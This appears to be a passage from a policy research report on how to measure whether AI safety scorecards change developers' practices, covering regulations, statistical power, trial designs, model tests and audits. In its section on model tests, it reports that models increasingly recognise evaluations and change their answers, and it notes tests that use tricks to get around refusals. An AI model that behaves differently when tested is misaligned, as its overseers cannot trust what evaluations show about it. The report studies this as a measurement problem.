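California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In September 2026, six companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and they have since agreed on deadlines (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

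| Date | Rule or commitment | What it asks of developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Documentation such as summaries of training data; a voluntary code of practice helps companies show that they comply | In force |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports within 15 days | In force |
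| 31 December 2026 | White House accord, first deadline | An internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety | Voluntary; deadline still ahead |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | A public safety framework, reports on new models, and incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted; registration open |
| Start of 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties to California's, plus independent audits | Enacted; not yet in force |
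| 31 January 2027 | White House accord, second deadline | Minimum standards for internal controls, and a review by an independent board committee | Voluntary; deadline still ahead |

Laws such as New York's RAISE Act give companies stronger reasons to act than a scorecard does. The act lets the state fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

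Government requirements also take effect close to key dates in the disclosure schemes. AIWI launched its campaign for whistleblowing policies three days before the European duties began. FLI published its December 2025 edition less than a month before the Californian law took effect. The OECD's next cut-off for HAIP reports is 15 January 2027, two weeks after the New York law takes effect. A developer that hires an auditor in December to satisfy the White House can mention it in a HAIP report in January and perhaps get a better grade from FLI later in the year, even if neither scheme influenced the decision.

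Excluding every change that a law requires could underestimate the effect of scorecards, because scorecards may have influenced the laws. California's advisers used the Transparency Index to decide where companies should disclose more. If their advice shaped SB 53, some of the law's apparent effect is due to the index.

The state laws are less of a problem for studying ordinary companies. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and many of its duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. It does not normally cover an insurer that buys an AI system to sort claims. Other laws may affect the insurer, but if researchers divide companies at random, those laws should affect both groups about equally.

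### Nine developers are too few

Suppose a researcher could randomly choose four of the nine developers in the FLI Index for a new ranking and leave the other five alone. Assume that changes in companies' grades normally vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The effect then has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups would vary by chance:

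2.8 × 0.5 × √(1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 0.94.

Only an effect of at least about 0.9 points, almost a full letter grade, would reliably show up. The formula slightly underestimates this minimum for such small groups, and adjusting for their size raises it to about 1.1.

The assumed variation is a little higher than that observed so far. The standard deviation of changes in FLI's scores was 0.44 between the first two editions and about 0.26 between each later pair. Even at 0.26, the ranking would have to raise grades by nearly 0.6 points for the effect to be measurable. Meta made the largest gain between the last two editions, 0.22 points.

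A study this small could therefore find no effect even if ranking worked well. It could also find a large effect by chance, which a journalist might report as proof that shaming works.

A study that randomly split AICDI's companies could detect much smaller effects. The table uses the same 5% and 80% standards. The 30% starting point for HAIP filers is invented, while the 12% for AICDI is the share of companies that reported a human oversight policy.

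| Comparison | Starting point | Smallest effect likely to show up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 leading developers with 5 | Changes in grades vary by 0.5 points | About 0.9 points |
| 22 HAIP filers with 22 others | 30% have a given practice | A rise to almost 70% |
| 743 AICDI companies with 743 others | 12% report an oversight policy | A rise to about 17% |
| 1,486 AICDI companies with 1,486 others | 12% report an oversight policy | A rise to about 15.5% |

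With the full AICDI sample, a rise of between three and four percentage points would be large enough to detect, which means about 230 companies with a policy in one group and 178 in the other.

But some companies will not notice that they are in a scheme. If only a fifth of companies read the scorecard they receive, an average rise of 3.5 points across the group requires an average rise of 17.5 points among those that read it.

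### Random assignment to feedback, publication or ranking

The Thomson Reuters Foundation could randomly assign AICDI's companies to four groups of 743. For a year, the first group would get nothing. The second would get private scorecards. The third would get private scorecards, and the Foundation would also publish their data without ranks. The fourth would get the same treatment as the third, plus a public rank.

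Comparing the first two groups would show what companies learn from private feedback. The third group would show what publication adds, and the fourth would show what ranking adds to publication. The Wisconsin study could not separate the effects of publication and ranking.

The trial would require the Foundation to withhold a service that people value, since it already offers companies private scorecards and shares data with investors. It could promise everyone the full service after a year, so that most companies would only face a delay. Some would also object to being ranked without volunteering. The Foundation could rank them without their permission because it compiled their data from public documents, but they might then refuse to cooperate with later surveys.

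Companies in different groups would also influence each other, since a bank that gets nothing could read about a nearby bank's rank. The Foundation could reduce this by assigning whole clusters, such as all the banks in one country, to the same group. But companies in the same cluster tend to behave alike, so each one adds less information. With clusters of 20 companies and a modest within-cluster correlation of 0.05, the smallest effect that a two-way split could detect would rise from about 3.5 points to about 5.

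Measuring the outcome is harder. If researchers count only published policies, a successful trial would show that ranking changes disclosure, but not that it changes practice. They could also visit or interview a random sample of companies from each group to see whether those companies use their oversight policies. Checking 150 companies in each of two groups would be expensive, and if 30% of companies had working oversight at the start, the researchers could reliably detect a rise only if it reached about 45%.

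Even a good result would mostly be about companies that use AI. It might not apply to leading developers, which are less likely to fail through ignorance.

### Staggered publication

Evaluators who intend to publish every company's results can choose at random whose to publish first, as the researchers did in Ontario. This is easier to defend than leaving some companies out permanently. It works best if the gap between the first and later publications is long enough for companies to change something. A developer might be able to publish a policy within three months, but hiring a safety team would take longer.

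Delaying publication can also do harm. If a grader discovers that a developer has no plan for a dangerous model, few people would want the grader to withhold that finding for a year to improve a study. Graders could exclude urgent findings from the lottery, but the trial would then not measure the effect of publishing the most serious failings.

With only nine leading developers, it may be better to randomise the recommendations than the companies. FLI already makes several recommendations to each company. It could give each one 20 in private, 180 in total, and publish ten of each company's 20, chosen at random. A year later, outsiders or auditors could check which ones the companies had adopted. If companies adopted 10% of the unpublished recommendations, the study could probably detect an adoption rate of 26% or more for the published ones, assuming that companies decide on each recommendation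 separately.

Every company would be in both halves of the comparison, so differences between careful and careless developers would matter much less. A new law would also matter less, because the lottery should spread the recommendations covered by the law across both halves.

But this design has its own bias. A company with a fixed safety budget might move staff from a private recommendation to a public one. Adoption would then rise among the public recommendations and fall among the private ones, and the study would show a benefit even if total effort had stayed the same. Researchers would have to check whether companies were also adopting more recommendations overall, and for that they would again have a sample of only nine companies.

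### Tests of models as an outcome

Outsiders can test a model without relying on what its developer writes. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one set of tests on 1 December. The tests measure how often models refuse harmful requests, such as requests about offensive hacking or chemical weapons, and how often they answer harmless requests on the same subjects. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would get the best score. Some of the tests also use common tricks for getting around a refusal.

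*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes another new tracker, which found large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Such tests could serve as the outcome in a study of scorecards. They could also solve part of the yardstick problem, because researchers can run a new test on an old model if it is still available, whereas they can't learn how many staff a company assigned to safety in 2024 by rereading its documents.

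Companies can get good scores on these tests through different practices, though. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without additional safety filters. A company with a proprietary model could therefore improve its score by adding a filter, while a company with an open-weight model would have to change the model. The index also leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right response, and data privacy, where much depends on context.

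Models may also behave differently during a test. *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2025) warned that models increasingly show awareness that they are being evaluated and change their answers accordingly. If a newer model is better at recognising tests, its score could rise even if it treats ordinary users no better. Developers may also train their models to pass published tests. Researchers could keep some questions secret, as the Gender Shades team did with its photographs, though a developer may still see any question sent to its service.

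The main objection is that a test of a model does not measure governance. It can't show whether a safety team had enough time, or whether executives would have delayed the release if the team had found a problem. It would probably also have missed the contractor chats at Anthropic, because an outside tester uses the public version of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same objection to models that companies use internally and never release, since these can also cause harm.

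We should therefore treat a better test score as evidence of one kind of practice, the work a developer puts into making a model behave well. Test scores would be a suitable way to judge the effect of a scorecard that criticised companies for unsafe answers, but a poor way to judge a campaign for whistleblower protection.

### Auditors with inside access

Auditors can examine practices that model tests miss. Brundage and colleagues propose giving them secure access to governance records, training processes, staff and information about how a company divides its computing power. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and SaferAI, so they may benefit if companies adopt the proposal.

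They describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best that current assessments achieve. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest. The second level would be enough for many studies of disclosure schemes, because an auditor could record how long a company tested a model, who approved its release and whether anyone delayed it.

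METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outside review depends on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing. About two weeks later, METR published a much deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but according to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

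Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions also make METR's work harder to check, KSL reports. In a study of scorecards, auditors could avoid some of this difficulty by answering a short list of questions agreed in advance. Answering "Did the company lengthen its testing after the grade came out?" takes a yes or no and a date, which would reveal much less than an account of how the company trains its models.

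An audit can change what it measures. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and expected the company to revise the public version afterwards. If audits and a new ranking begin at the same time, researchers won't be able to tell which caused an improvement. Auditors would therefore need to visit companies before the ranking begins, and to visit unranked companies as often as ranked ones.

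Auditors may also lack independence from the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies it studies give it free access to their models. The White House accord expects companies to hire their own auditors, so a company could choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that prevent this, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers.

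Nine companies are too few for a statistical comparison, even with perfect audits, but audits could still show how a particular decision was made. Suppose FLI criticises a developer in July for having nobody with the power to stop a release, and the developer gives someone that power in October. An auditor could read the minutes and emails from the months in between. If they showed that managers had already drafted the change in May to comply with the Illinois law, FLI should get little credit. If the first draft cited FLI's criticism, the case for an effect would be much stronger.

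Companies would have to let auditors see those records, and executives who knew this might choose their words more carefully. Records that already exist are the least exposed to this problem. An auditor who starts work in January 2027 can still learn how a company approved its models in 2025 if the company kept the minutes.
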